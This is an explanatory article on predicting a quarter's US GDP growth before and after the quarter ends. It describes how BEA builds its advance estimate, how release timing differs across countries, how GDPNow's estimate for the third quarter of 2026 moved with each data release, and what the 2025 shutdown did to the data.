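# Nowcasting and backcasting a quarter's GDP growth before the first official estimate

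## Predicting a quarter that has ended but not been measured

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the most widely used measure of how much an economy produces. Statistical agencies estimate it for every quarter, but their first figure appears weeks or, in some countries, months after the quarter ends, because the surveys and trade records they use take time to arrive. Central banks and investors want to know sooner, so economists predict the figure. They call the prediction a nowcast if they make it during the quarter, and a backcast if they make it after the quarter ends but before the agency publishes.

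A backcast estimates GDP growth for a quarter that has already ended. The quarter's car sales and shipments have taken place, but nobody yet knows what totals the statistical agency will report.

### GDP growth and the annual rate

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles GDP for the United States. Its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines GDP as the value of the goods and services that private industry and government produce, minus the value of what they use up in producing them. A bakery, for example, contributes the price of its bread minus the cost of its flour. GDP also equals the sum of household consumption, private investment, government spending and exports, minus imports.

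Growth in that total means little without a correction for inflation. In the third quarter of 2026, output at current prices rose at an annual rate of 5.6 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Real GDP, which excludes price changes, rose at 3.4 percent, so a little over two points of the increase came from higher prices.

The 3.4 percent is not the amount by which output rose over the three months, which was 0.8 percent. It is what output would gain over a year if it went on growing at the quarter's pace. BEA computes this annual rate by compounding:

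growth at an annual rate = ((Y₂ / Y₁)⁴ − 1) × 100

Here Y₁ is real GDP in the previous quarter and Y₂ is real GDP in the quarter itself. In BEA's own example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth. The ratio is 1.009911, a rise of 0.99 percent. Its fourth power is about 1.0402, so the annualized growth rate was 4.0 percent. Compounding the rounded 0.8 percent change for 2026 gives 3.2 percent rather than BEA's 3.4 percent, because BEA compounds the unrounded change, which must have been close to 0.84 percent.

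BEA states quarterly growth at an annual rate so that readers can compare a quarter with a whole year. It does not do so for monthly series such as personal income, where compounding would exaggerate the month-to-month changes. Annualising exaggerates quarterly changes too, though less, and it also enlarges forecast errors. A forecaster who misjudges the three-month change by 0.1 point is wrong by about 0.4 point at an annual rate. European agencies do not annualise. The headline figure for the same quarter in *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026), a release from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, equals about 1.6 percent at an annual rate. The conversion is almost meaningless for Ireland, where GDP fell 7.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and rose 10.2 percent in the second. The annual rate for that rise would be 47 percent.

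American forecasters quote their predictions at the annual rate too, and "GDP growth" without further qualification means that rate.

### Forecast, nowcast and backcast

The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September. BEA published its first official estimate, called the advance estimate, at 8:30 a.m. on 29 October. The second estimate followed on 25 November, and BEA's *Release Schedule* lists the third for 23 December. The three estimates usually come about one, two and three months after the quarter ends (BEA, 2024).

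These dates define three periods for predicting growth in that quarter, known as the reference quarter. A prediction made in June or earlier was a forecast, one made between 1 July and 30 September was a nowcast, and one made from 1 October until the morning of the 29th was a backcast. On 3 September, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), a public statistical model run by one of the US central bank's regional banks, estimated growth at 4.7 percent. This was a nowcast because nearly four weeks of the quarter remained, but it used rather old information, since the trade report released that morning covered July.

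Few people in the field use these words so strictly. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013), a survey issued as a European Central Bank working paper, defines now-casting as prediction of the present together with "the very near future and the very recent past". By that definition, a backcast is a kind of nowcast. The Atlanta Fed also uses a single word for both. Its GDPNow calendar for the third quarter of 2026 began on 30 July, the day BEA first published a figure for the second quarter, and ended on 28 October, the day before the advance estimate. For most of July, GDPNow was therefore still estimating second-quarter growth. Of the 21 scheduled updates for the third quarter, seven fell in October, after the quarter had ended. The Atlanta Fed makes no judgemental adjustments and does not change the code until BEA has published its estimate, so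 the same model produced the September nowcasts and the October backcasts.

### Where economic nowcasting came from

Economists took the word "nowcasting" from meteorology, where forecasters had long used it for predictions of the weather over the next few hours. Before economists adopted the name or built nowcasting models, central banks and finance ministries made such predictions by combining judgement with bridge equations, which are regressions that use monthly indicators such as industrial production to predict quarterly GDP or one of its components. The Atlanta Fed credits Lawrence Klein with pioneering many of these methods and cites a 1989 paper by Klein and E. Sojo.

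A formal statistical framework emerged in the 2000s. In their 2013 survey, Bańbura and colleagues trace it to Evans in 2005 and to Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small in 2008. Giannone and Reichlin co-wrote that survey, so they are partly crediting their own work. In the 2008 approach, a single model forecasts every data release it follows. When a release arrives, the difference between the released figure and the forecast changes the estimate of GDP, by an amount that depends on how informative that series is. A forecaster can then explain why the estimate moved, which is harder to do with a collection of separate regressions. Kearns (2025) gives much the same history in *Forecasting the Present in Developing Economies*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, dating the first work to 2002 and the formal framework to the 2008 paper.

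The Federal Reserve Board was the first to use the 2008 model, in a project that began in 2003. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund followed with their own versions, and by 2013 Bańbura and colleagues could list studies for countries from Norway to China. Forecasters focus on this short horizon because, as the survey generally found, both institutional and model forecasts of GDP improve substantially on an assumption of constant growth only for the current quarter and the one just past.

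In the United States, the Atlanta, New York and St. Louis Feds publish nowcasts, and firms such as Moody's Analytics produce proprietary ones. The most important readers are probably the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Before their meetings, the Board's staff gives them a projection of the advance estimate. Much smaller institutions also use nowcasting. Kearns reports that staff at the National Bank of Rwanda include it in their briefings before each quarterly policy meeting, and that Samoa's central bank, with fewer than 90 employees, is two years into a formal system.

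### Uncertainty about events and uncertainty about records

The same model can predict third-quarter GDP growth both before and after the quarter ends on 30 September. The distinction still matters because what the forecaster does not know changes once the quarter is over.

In June 2026, someone predicting third-quarter growth was uncertain about what households, firms and governments would do between July and September. Exports, for instance, later fell, and investment rose. The forecaster was also uncertain about what BEA's sources would record of this activity and how BEA would use those records to estimate growth. The uncertainty about what people and institutions would do during the quarter shrank each day and was gone by 1 October. A dock strike in October could have reduced output in the fourth quarter but not in the third.

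Considerable uncertainty about the records remained after the quarter ended. According to the definition in BEA's *Advance quarterly estimates*, the source data for most components of GDP cover two or three months of the quarter and are open to revision. For example, BEA had scheduled the full trade report for September for 4 November, six days after the advance estimate, so it had to estimate the quarter's exports and imports before that report was out. A backcaster is therefore trying to predict the figure that BEA will publish from incomplete information.

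Predicting the first official estimate can be different from predicting how much the country produced. A forecast of 4.3 percent growth made on 28 October would have missed the first estimate, published the next day, by 0.9 point. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 4.3 percent.

Once a quarter has ended, a forecaster can also estimate its growth by copying the statistical agency's procedure. The Atlanta Fed quotes a 2009 paper in which the economists Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright use this method to explain the precision of the Federal Reserve staff's estimates. The staff reproduce key parts of the process that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses to build the figure, and so come close to the announcement before BEA makes it. Copying BEA's process also helps somewhat in forecasting next year's growth, but only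 after the forecaster has guessed next year's events, for which there is no published procedure.

The end of a quarter does not fully separate the two uncertainties, because later events can still affect how the quarter is recorded. Firms answer surveys late or not at all, and agencies change their assumptions. In rare cases, the agency cancels a release. After the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025, BEA (2025) announced that it had cancelled the advance estimate for the third quarter, which had been due in October. It said it would instead publish an initial estimate on 23 December, with an updated one on 22 January in place of the usual second and third.

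The cancellation is notable because BEA's release dates are normally firm and known months ahead. Its schedule for the whole of 2027 is already on its website. A backcaster can normally expect to learn how far off a prediction was within about four weeks of the quarter's end, but for the third quarter of 2025 the wait was twelve weeks. The next quarter's estimate was also late. The Atlanta Fed's calendar put its last nowcast for the end of 2025 on 19 February 2026, seven weeks after the year ended. The wait returned to about a month for the first quarter of 2026.

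### How long the wait is in different countries

The length of the backcasting period depends on the statistical agency. These are the dates for the third quarter of 2026 in three large economies.

| Economy | First official estimate | Days after 30 September | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 October | 29 | 25 November |
| Euro area | 30 October | 30 | 13 November |
| United Kingdom | 12 November | 43 | 22 December |

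When Bańbura and colleagues wrote in 2013, Britain published its first GDP figure about a month after the quarter ended, two to three weeks before the euro area did. The euro area's figure now comes first, because its statisticians chose to publish sooner while Britain's chose to wait for more data.

*Earlier European GDP release*, by Italy's statistical office, Istat, explains that from 29 April 2016 Eurostat brought its first estimate of euro area GDP forward from 45 days after the quarter to 30. National offices, which take part voluntarily, had to send in their own estimates two weeks earlier, often with the third month wholly or partly estimated. The October 2026 figure drew on 19 member states, which account for 96 percent of euro area GDP. After the first estimate, Eurostat publishes a flash estimate at about 45 days and fuller accounts at about 65 and 110.

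Britain, by contrast, delayed its first estimate. Until 2018 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published it just 25 days after the quarter ended, using data on output but none on spending or income (Scruton 2018, *Monthly GDP*, ONS blog). After two outside reviews urged the office to balance speed against data quality, it moved the first quarterly estimate to about 40 days so that it could use more data and, it hoped, make fewer revisions afterwards (ONS 2018). The date in the table comes from ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026). Since July 2018 the ONS has also published monthly GDP, so forecasters have official figures for the early part of a quarter before the quarterly total is published.

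The wait is longer in poorer countries. Kearns puts it at two months in some major emerging economies and more than three in parts of the developing world. Kenya's statistics bureau takes about three months to publish its estimate. The country's central bank can start to gauge a quarter a week after it ends, using private data on consumer spending. Figures on remittances arrive after two weeks, and trade, tourism and electricity data after about 40 days. The bank therefore has most of its evidence about seven weeks before the official estimate.

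About a third of countries publish GDP only once a year. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is one of them, and its annual figures come late. Economists there nowcast GDP using copper and cobalt production, the money supply, satellite readings of light at night and Google searches. They have no official quarterly figures to check their quarterly estimates against.

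## How the first official estimate is made

BEA also has to predict part of the quarter, because some of the records it needs do not exist yet when it publishes its advance estimate. It fills the gaps with assumptions, so the figure that forecasters try to predict depends partly on BEA's own predictions.

### Building a quarter from monthly records

Nobody adds up every sale in the American economy four times a year. Landefeld, Seskin and Fraumeni (2008), in *Taking the Pulse of the Economy*, explain that the US accounts rest on detailed economic censuses and other information that becomes available only once every five years. In between, BEA carries the figures forward with monthly, quarterly and annual indicators. For a typical component, the step from one quarter to the next is a simple proportion:

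spending this quarter = spending last quarter × (indicator this quarter / indicator last quarter)

The indicator does not have to measure the component itself. It only has to grow at about the same rate.

BEA builds GDP from the expenditure side, so it needs an indicator for each kind of spending by households, firms, governments and foreign buyers. The notes to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) list many of these indicators. For spending on hospitals and outpatient care, BEA relied mainly on the employment, earnings and hours of health workers. For research and development, it combined payroll data with the research expenses in companies' financial reports. For computers and other information equipment, it used Census Bureau data on manufacturers' shipments together with its own accounts of international transactions. It needs the trade data because some American-made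 equipment is exported and much of what American firms buy is imported.

Some of these indicators are much closer to their target than others. Retail sales record what shoppers spent, but hospital payrolls record the labor hospitals used, so they miss the increase in output if the same staff treat more patients. Firms report the book value of their inventories to the Census Bureau, and a steel merchant's stock can rise in book value while the tonnage stays the same. BEA has to remove that gain before it counts the change in inventories as output.

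### Which records arrive in time

BEA publishes a spreadsheet called "key source data and assumptions" with each advance estimate, including the one for the third quarter of 2026. The spreadsheet contains monthly figures for the main series and BEA's own values for months that the source agencies have not yet reported. For the third quarter of 2023, BEA (2023) also listed the series for which it had data for all three months. The first row of the table below follows that list, and the other rows are based on BEA's other releases and the publication dates of the missing reports.

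| Records on release day | Parts of GDP |
|---|---|
| All three months | Consumer goods; shipments of capital equipment; motor vehicle sales and inventories; manufacturing, wholesale and retail inventories; exports and imports of goods; federal outlays; consumer, producer and international prices |
| Two months, with the third assumed | Construction; exports and imports of services |
| Mostly indirect indicators | Health care; research and development |
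| Incomplete or missing | Many other consumer services |

For the last group, BEA uses private card-payment data and measures of volume such as patient visits, or extends the recent trend.

The first row used to list fewer series. For the third quarter of 2015, BEA had complete figures for retail sales and goods trade but not for wholesale inventories (BEA 2015). A year later, the Census Bureau published September figures for wholesale and retail inventories two days before the GDP release, and BEA used them in the advance estimate (BEA 2016). BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2018) lists complete inventory data only for durable-goods manufacturing, whereas the 2023 list covers all manufacturing. Forecasters see these early reports too. Before 2016, anyone predicting the third-quarter advance estimate had to guess more of the September data than a forecaster does now, and also had to guess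 what BEA would assume for the missing figures.

Consumer spending on services is about 47 percent of GDP, judging by BEA's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, when it grew 3.4 percent and added 1.59 points to GDP growth. The same calculation for consumer goods, using figures for all of 2025, gives about 21 percent. Nearly half of GDP is therefore in the category with the least early data, though some services, especially rents, change slowly enough for a trend to predict them well.

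### Filling in a missing month

An older version of the spreadsheet shows how an assumption enters the estimate. For the third quarter of 2007, BEA (2007) printed the following figures for new nonresidential construction, in billions of dollars at annual rates:

| April | May | June | July | August | September (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336.3 | 343.3 | 346.3 | 345.5 | 353.4 | 349.5 |

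BEA assumed that construction fell by 1.1 percent in September. That puts the third-quarter average at 349.5, up from 342.0 in the second quarter, an annual growth rate of 9.1 percent before adjusting for prices. If BEA had assumed that September matched August, growth would have been 10.7 percent. The assumption was based on a preliminary August figure that could still change.

The effect on GDP was much smaller, because construction of this kind was only about 2.5 percent of the economy. A mistake of e percent in the third month changes the quarter's total for that component by about e/3 percent. Multiplying by the component's share of GDP, s, and by four for the annual rate gives:

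error in GDP growth ≈ 4/3 × s × e

For construction in 2007, a difference of 1.1 percent in September changed GDP growth by about 0.04 percentage point. Consumer services make up 47 percent of GDP, so an error of half a percent in one month would change GDP growth by 0.3 point.

### Removing price changes and adding up

BEA next divides the spending on each component by a price index to find the change in quantity. To combine the components, it calculates the growth in total quantities twice, once at the previous quarter's prices and once at the current quarter's, and takes the geometric mean of the two. It then links these quarterly growth rates into a chain. This method, called chain-weighting, keeps each component's weight up to date as prices and spending change.

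Price indexes are normally among the most complete of the early sources. In October 2025, however, the federal government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting consumer prices. BEA filled the gap with the geometric mean of the seasonally adjusted indexes for the months on either side:

October index = √(September index × November index)

This assumes that prices rose by the same percentage in each of the two months. If October's true price level was 0.1 percent higher than the assumed one, the estimate of consumer price inflation for the quarter was about 0.13 percentage point too low at an annual rate, and the estimate of GDP growth was about 0.09 point too high. The error is small but likely permanent, because nobody can go back and collect the prices.

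The shutdown also affected the quarter through an accounting convention. Furloughed federal employees later received back pay, so the government's wage bill in dollars did not fall. But they had worked fewer hours, and BEA treated the difference as a temporary rise in the price of their labour. BEA estimated that the lost services took about 1.0 percentage point off real GDP growth, which came out at 1.4 percent. A forecaster who looked only at federal pay would have missed this effect.

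BEA made another adjustment to the same quarter's exports. Americans had shipped more silver bars abroad as an investment, and BEA removed the increase because its national accounts do not treat trade in precious metals as investment. Anyone who fed the trade figures straight into a model would have overstated exports. (BEA's treatment of pharmaceutical inventories in 2025 also required a special adjustment.)

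### The second and third estimates

Over the next two months, BEA replaces its assumptions with data. The September figures for construction and services trade arrive, and the source agencies revise their July and August figures. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Services Survey, which asks service firms for their revenue, comes out too late for the advance estimate but later replaces many indirect indicators. *An Overview of BEA's Source Data and Estimating Methods for Quarterly GDP* describes a regular schedule of revisions in which fuller data gradually replace early sources, some of which are less complete or detailed than BEA would like.

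BEA usually publishes the first figures on income with the second estimate. Gross domestic income is the sum of wages, profits and other incomes earned in production. In principle it equals GDP, because every dollar spent on output is someone's income, but BEA estimates it from largely different sources. For the third quarter of 2026, BEA put real growth in gross domestic income at 4.4 percent, close to the 4.3 percent for GDP. The advance estimate also leaves out corporate profits, and BEA's *Quick Guide* (2020) notes that for the fourth quarter they appear only with the third estimate. BEA publishes figures by industry with the third estimate every quarter.

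In its second estimate for the third quarter of 2026, BEA raised real growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, but it raised growth at current prices by less, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent. About two thirds of the revision to real growth therefore came from higher spending and a third from a lower estimate of price growth. Consumer price inflation stayed at 2.1 percent, so the price revision must have come mainly from other parts of GDP, such as investment. Even a series with all three months available on release day can be revised later.

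The delayed first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 combined data and methods that BEA normally uses for the advance and second estimates (BEA 2025), so BEA had more evidence for it than it usually has for an advance estimate. A forecaster trying to match it had to work out which of the late reports BEA would use.

### Flash estimates in Europe

Eurostat estimates euro area GDP growth by combining growth rates from national statistical offices, whereas BEA estimates US GDP from monthly records. Eurostat makes no separate estimate for countries that have not supplied an early one, which in effect assumes they grew at roughly the average rate of the others. The risk of error is modest when the missing countries account for only 4 percent of euro area GDP, as they did in October 2026. If their output grew one percentage point faster over the quarter than the other countries' output, the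 euro area figure would be 0.04 point too low.

National statistical offices do most of the guesswork. Moauro, Kiriliauskaite and colleagues (2016) wrote *Overview of GDP flash estimation methods* to guide them when Eurostat was planning its 30-day estimate. Thirty days after the quarter ends, an office commonly lacks the last month or two of a monthly series, and for some components it has no data for the quarter at all. The guidance divides the methods for filling these gaps into two groups.

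Suppose a statistician has retail sales for July and August and needs to estimate household consumption for the third quarter. In the direct approach, the statistician estimates consumption from the available data with a regression or similar model. In the indirect approach, the statistician forecasts September's retail sales and then applies the office's usual procedure to the completed series, which uses an indicator to divide less frequent totals into quarters. If a component has no indicator, the statistician extrapolates it from its own past values. The indirect approach is closer to BEA's practice. It also makes revisions easier to explain, since the statistician can replace the September forecast with the actual figure and see what changes.

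*A Leading Indicator of Economic Activity* (García Carreira, López Fernández and Rodríguez Corrochano, 2026), a working paper from Spain's statistical office, reviews how several countries measure output early. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics compiles monthly GDP from the output of services, production and construction, because monthly data on spending and income are too sparse. Its first figure for a month uses about 80 percent of the source data that would normally go into a quarterly estimate. It estimates the rest with short-term forecasting models fitted to past data.

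The ONS asks service firms about their turnover every month, which gives this approach an advantage in services, where the American one is weakest. But GDP counts the value a firm adds to its inputs, and early data seldom show how much firms spent on inputs. Statisticians usually have to assume that value added moves in line with turnover. This assumption fails when, for example, a restaurant starts to buy in meals that it used to cook.

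Spain and Germany publish their first quarterly estimates after about 30 days. Germany's office uses only official indicators for its published figure, but it has also experimented with an estimate after ten days that adds business surveys, financial data, electricity production and weather data. García Carreira and colleagues expect that the earlier an estimate is made, the more missing data statisticians have to fill in and, probably, the larger the later revisions.

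One form of nowcasting applies the methods of the first quarterly estimate to incomplete data and forecasts whatever is missing. This differs little in kind from a flash estimate. The statistical office's main advantage is that it may see survey returns before anyone else does. This advantage is probably smaller in the United States, where BEA takes most of its monthly data from reports that the Census Bureau and other agencies have already published.

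### What a forecaster gains by copying the agency

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model adds up forecasts of 13 components of GDP, using methods that mimic BEA's and much of the same public data. How useful this is depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

Let g be the true growth of output, which nobody observes. BEA's advance estimate a and the forecaster's prediction b both contain errors:

a = g + c + d

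b = g + c + e

The error c is common to both, because BEA and the forecaster use the same incomplete surveys and make the same assumptions about missing months. The error d is BEA's alone, and e is the forecaster's alone. On release day, the forecaster's miss is

b − a = e − d

while the error about the economy is

b − g = c + e

The common error cancels out of the first expression but remains in the second. A forecaster who learns BEA's methods can reduce e and predict the announcement more closely, but c does not change.

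Suppose output grew by 4.0 percent, but the usual assumption about September lowers BEA's first estimate to 3.5 percent. On release day, a forecaster who made the same assumption and predicted 3.6 percent appears to have missed by 0.1 point, although the prediction was 0.4 point below actual growth. Another forecaster, who had better information about September and correctly predicted 4.0 percent, appears to have missed by 0.5 point.

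Part of the shared error shows up when later estimates replace the assumed September figures with real ones. The rest can last indefinitely. For example, a forecaster who used BEA's formula to fill in the missing October 2025 prices shares any mistake in it, and later revisions will probably not reveal that mistake.

Copying BEA's use of retail sales and manufacturers' shipments helps a forecaster estimate actual growth as well as predict the announcement, because these data are among the best evidence of what happened in a quarter. The two aims call for different figures when BEA has to assume a value and the forecaster has reason to think otherwise. BEA publishes its assumptions together with the estimate, so a forecaster has to infer them in advance from earlier spreadsheets. If private data suggest a better September figure than the one BEA is likely to assume, a trader betting on the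 announcement should still use BEA's likely figure, while a central bank that wants to know how fast the economy is growing should use the better one.

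## What forecasters know at each date before the release

A forecaster trying to reproduce BEA's first estimate can use only the reports published so far. These reports follow different schedules, so on any date the data are more recent for some parts of the economy than for others.

### The information set and its ragged edge

Economists call everything that agencies have published by a given date the information set. For a series i, such as retail sales, let Tᵢ(v) be the latest month for which a figure exists on date v. The information set is then

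Ω(v) = all figures xᵢ(t) with t ≤ Tᵢ(v), for every series i

A new release moves one of the Tᵢ forward by a month and often revises older figures. On 30 September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Monthly Advance Economic Indicators Report, August 2026* (2026) put the August goods trade deficit at $132.6 billion. Four weeks later, the bureau released the September figure and revised August's to $132.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Goods Trade Deficit Widens to $134.9 Billion in September* (2026).

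The table gives the latest month available for seven series on four dates in 2026.

| Series | 30 July | 3 September | 30 September | 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of manufacturers | June | August | August | September |
| Retail sales | June | July | August | September |
| Durable-goods orders and shipments | June | July | August | September |
| Goods trade | June | July | August | September |
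| Total consumer spending | June | July | August | August |
| Construction spending | May | July | July | August |
| Services trade | May | July | July | August |

On 28 October, for example, a forecaster could see September's retail sales but only August's construction. Bańbura and colleagues call this uneven end of the data by its common name, the "ragged" or "jagged" edge. A forecaster who used only complete months would have to discard the September figures. Nowcasting models keep them and forecast the missing figures.

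Revisions are harder to handle. According to the Atlanta Fed, GDPNow generally doesn't try to predict how new data will change BEA's figures for earlier quarters. Inventories are an exception because their contribution to GDP growth depends on the change in inventory investment from the previous quarter, so a revision to that quarter's investment alters growth in the current one.

### Early surveys and late counts

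The first report on any month is usually a survey. The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), an association of purchasing managers, asks its members whether orders, output and employment at their firms rose, fell or stayed the same. It publishes an index of the manufacturers' answers on the first working day of the following month. The index shows how widespread an improvement is but not the dollar value of what firms produced, and BEA has little direct use for it.

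Retail sales, factory shipments, construction and trade figures are counts or estimates of actual transactions, and BEA uses them to build GDP. They come out later than surveys do. For September 2026, the manufacturing survey came out one day after the month ended, retail sales after 15 days, durable goods after 27 and goods trade after 28. Total consumer spending took 29 days, construction 33 and the full trade report 35.

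Forecasters call surveys "soft" data and direct measures of economic activity "hard" data. Reviewing earlier studies, Bańbura and colleagues found that a series' usefulness depends on when it appears as well as on how closely it follows GDP, and that surveys matter most early in the quarter, when few hard data are available. Timeliness alone is not enough, though. Adding daily financial data, such as share prices and interest rates, to their own model of US GDP did not make its estimates more precise.

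Some kinds of report move an estimate more than others. On 1 May 2026, the manufacturing survey alone lowered GDPNow's estimate for the second quarter from 3.7 to 3.5 percent, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026). On 29 August 2025, the first trade, inventory and consumer spending figures for July raised the third-quarter estimate from 2.2 to 3.5 percent. Most of that increase came from trade, as the estimated contribution of net exports to growth rose from -0.36 to 0.59 percentage points.

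### The third quarter of 2026, release by release

Every report on GDPNow's July 2026 calendar covered May or June, so the model's first estimate for the third quarter, about 5.0 percent on 30 July, used no calendar reports on that quarter. Two working days later the estimate had risen to 6.2 percent, according to a headline from the financial news service Newsquawk, *Atlanta Fed GDPnow (Q3): 6.2% (prev. 5.0%)*. The new information that day was the July manufacturing survey and June construction spending.

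| Date | Main new data since the row above | GDPNow estimate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | First estimate for the second quarter; June consumer spending | 5.0 |
| 3 August | July manufacturing survey; June construction | 6.2 |
| 18 August | June trade; July retail sales, industrial production and housing starts | 4.0 |
| 3 September | July consumer spending, durable goods, construction and trade | 4.7 |
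| 17 September | August retail sales and housing starts | 5.1 |
| 30 September | August durable goods, consumer spending, goods trade and inventories | 3.7 |
| 15 October | August construction and full trade report; September retail sales | 3.6 |
| 20 October | September housing starts and industrial production | 3.5 |
| 27 October | September durable goods | 3.4 |
| 28 October | September goods trade and inventories | 3.3 |

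GDPNow's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 fell sharply in August. It had already dropped to 4.3 percent before an update took it to 4.0 (Newsquawk, *Atlanta Fed GDP Now (Q3 2026): 4.0% (prev. 4.3%)*, 2026). It then climbed for a month. On 17 September, the economist Menzie Chinn wrote in *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters* (2026), a post on the blog Econbrowser, that GDPNow was well above other nowcasts. He gave the model's estimate of consumption growth as 4.1 percent.

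By 30 September the estimate had fallen by 1.4 percentage points. Weaker consumption explains less than a third of the drop. The model's estimate of consumption growth had fallen to 3.5 percent, and because consumption is about 68 percent of GDP, this lowered the GDP estimate by 0.4 point. Trade is the most likely source of most of the rest. The report published that morning showed that the goods deficit had widened by $13.7 billion between July and August. If the wider deficit lasted through September, it would add about $27 billion to the quarter's goods deficit, or 0.34 percent of a quarterly GDP of roughly $8 trillion. That would take 1.4 points off annualized growth, before allowing for prices and for imported goods that raise investment or stocks.

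GDPNow's estimate for household consumption and private fixed investment combined was 4.7 percent on both 17 September and 28 October, according to Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026). So nearly all of the net fall in the GDP estimate between those dates came from trade, inventories and government.

The estimate changed little over seven updates in October. The Atlanta Fed (2026) gave the reasons for each change. Wholesale data on 8 October cut the contribution of inventories to growth from 2.07 to 1.98 points. A week later, strong retail sales raised expected consumption growth from 3.4 to 3.6 percent, but another inventory report partly offset the effect. On 20 October, small declines in fixed investment, net exports and government spending outweighed small gains elsewhere. Durable-goods data on 27 October lowered expected investment growth from 19.9 to 19.4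 percent.

The last report before the release was the Census Bureau's advance indicators for September, at 8:30 a.m. on 28 October. The goods deficit had unexpectedly widened again, to $134.9 billion. Imports were at a record because firms were buying capital goods for AI data centres, as reported in KSL's *Goods trade deficit widens as AI-related demand pushes imports to record high*. GDPNow's figure for the contribution of net exports went from −2.86 to −2.95 points, its figure for investment growth slipped to 19.1 percent, and the final estimate came out at 3.3 percent. BEA announced 3.4 percent the next morning. (The 3.2 percent that the Atlanta Fed published on 29 October is its first estimate for the fourth quarter.)

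Several September figures were still missing on that last day. Construction spending came out on 2 November, the full trade report with services on 4 November, and the complete wholesale report on 9 November. BEA lacked the construction and services trade figures too.

BEA compiles the consumer spending series itself and published September's total together with GDP. Before then, forecasters had seen September's retail sales, which cover mostly goods, but had no comparable figure for services. They therefore learned only on release day that real consumer spending had stalled in September (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*, Fortune).

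### Why the first months count most

Missing a stall in September added little to forecasters' errors, because growth in the last month of a quarter has a small effect on the quarter's total.

Let y be the logarithm of output in a month, so that the difference between two months is approximately the growth between them. Call growth in May g₁, in June g₂, in July g₃, in August g₄ and in September g₅, each measured from the month before. Growth from the second quarter to the third is roughly the average of y over July, August and September minus its average over April, May and June. Pairing the months gives

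G ≈ ⅓ × [(y_Jul − y_Apr) + (y_Aug − y_May) + (y_Sep − y_Jun)]

Each difference spans three months of growth:

y_Jul − y_Apr = g₁ + g₂ + g₃

y_Aug − y_May = g₂ + g₃ + g₄

y_Sep − y_Jun = g₃ + g₄ + g₅

Adding them up gives

G ≈ ⅓ × (g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ + 2g₄ + g₅)

July's growth counts three times as much as September's toward third-quarter GDP growth, because a jump in output that lasts raises all three months of the quarter if it comes in July but only one if it comes in September. Growth in May and June also matters because it sets the level from which the third quarter starts, but it has less effect on growth between the two quarters because it also raises part of the second.

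Multiplying by four gives the annual rate. The table shows what happens if a forecaster misjudges one month's growth by 0.3 point and gets the others right.

| Month | Weight in quarterly growth | Effect of a 0.3-point error on the annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| May | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| June | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| July | 1 | 1.2 |
| August | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| September | 1/3 | 0.4 |

The 2007 construction figures can be used to check the formula. From May to September, monthly spending changed by 2.08, 0.87, −0.23, 2.29 and −1.10 percent, though BEA had assumed the September figure. The formula gives quarterly growth of 2.20 percent, compared with 2.19 percent from the quarterly totals. More than half of that growth came from the May and June changes. If construction had stayed at its June level from July to September, third-quarter growth would still have been 1.27 percent, or 5.2 percent at an annual rate.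 Forecasters call this head start the carry-over. It is one reason a construction figure for June could move a third-quarter estimate in August 2026.

The formula also shows how quickly uncertainty can shrink. If the five monthly growth rates vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of quarterly growth is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 19. Data through June remove 5 of these 19 parts of the variance, July's figure removes 9, and August's removes 4. That leaves one part, or about 5 percent, for September, so the typical error is √(1/19), or 23 percent, of what it was before any of the five figures arrived.

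Actual forecasters do worse than this because many parts of GDP have no adequate monthly figures and agencies revise the months they have already published. Errors can partly cancel, however. If a report overstates July's sales by 0.3 percent but gets August right, measured growth is 0.3 point too high in July and 0.3 point too low in August. This overstates the annual rate by 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 point, the same as an equal error in September alone. An error in July has its full 1.2-point effect only if it carries into the level of every later month.

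Real consumer spending stalled in September 2026. A forecaster who had expected a fairly ordinary rise of 0.2 percent that month would have overestimated the quarter's consumption growth by 0.27 percentage point at an annual rate and its GDP growth by about 0.2 point.

### The 2025 shutdown

In an ordinary quarter, estimates tend to improve as the release approaches, but new data arrive over the same period, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of data. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 separated the two. It began on 1 October, the day after the third quarter ended, and lasted until 12 November. The statistical agencies stopped publishing, so forecasters had hardly any new official data for most of the normal backcasting period.

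The table compares the release dates of several reports for that quarter with those of the same reports a year later. The 2025 dates come from the release list the Atlanta Fed (2025) published with its estimates.

| Report | For the third quarter of 2025 | For the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, August | 17 November | 1 October |
| Full trade report, August | 19 November | 6 October |
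| Retail sales, September | 25 November | 15 October |
| Durable goods, September | 26 November | 27 October |
| Consumer spending, September | 5 December | 29 October |
| Full trade report, September | 11 December | 4 November |

Some reports did not arrive in time to help. The same list, which runs to 11 December, has no housing starts report after the one on 17 September and no advance report on September's trade and inventories. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025), which replaced the advance and second estimates, came out on 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended.

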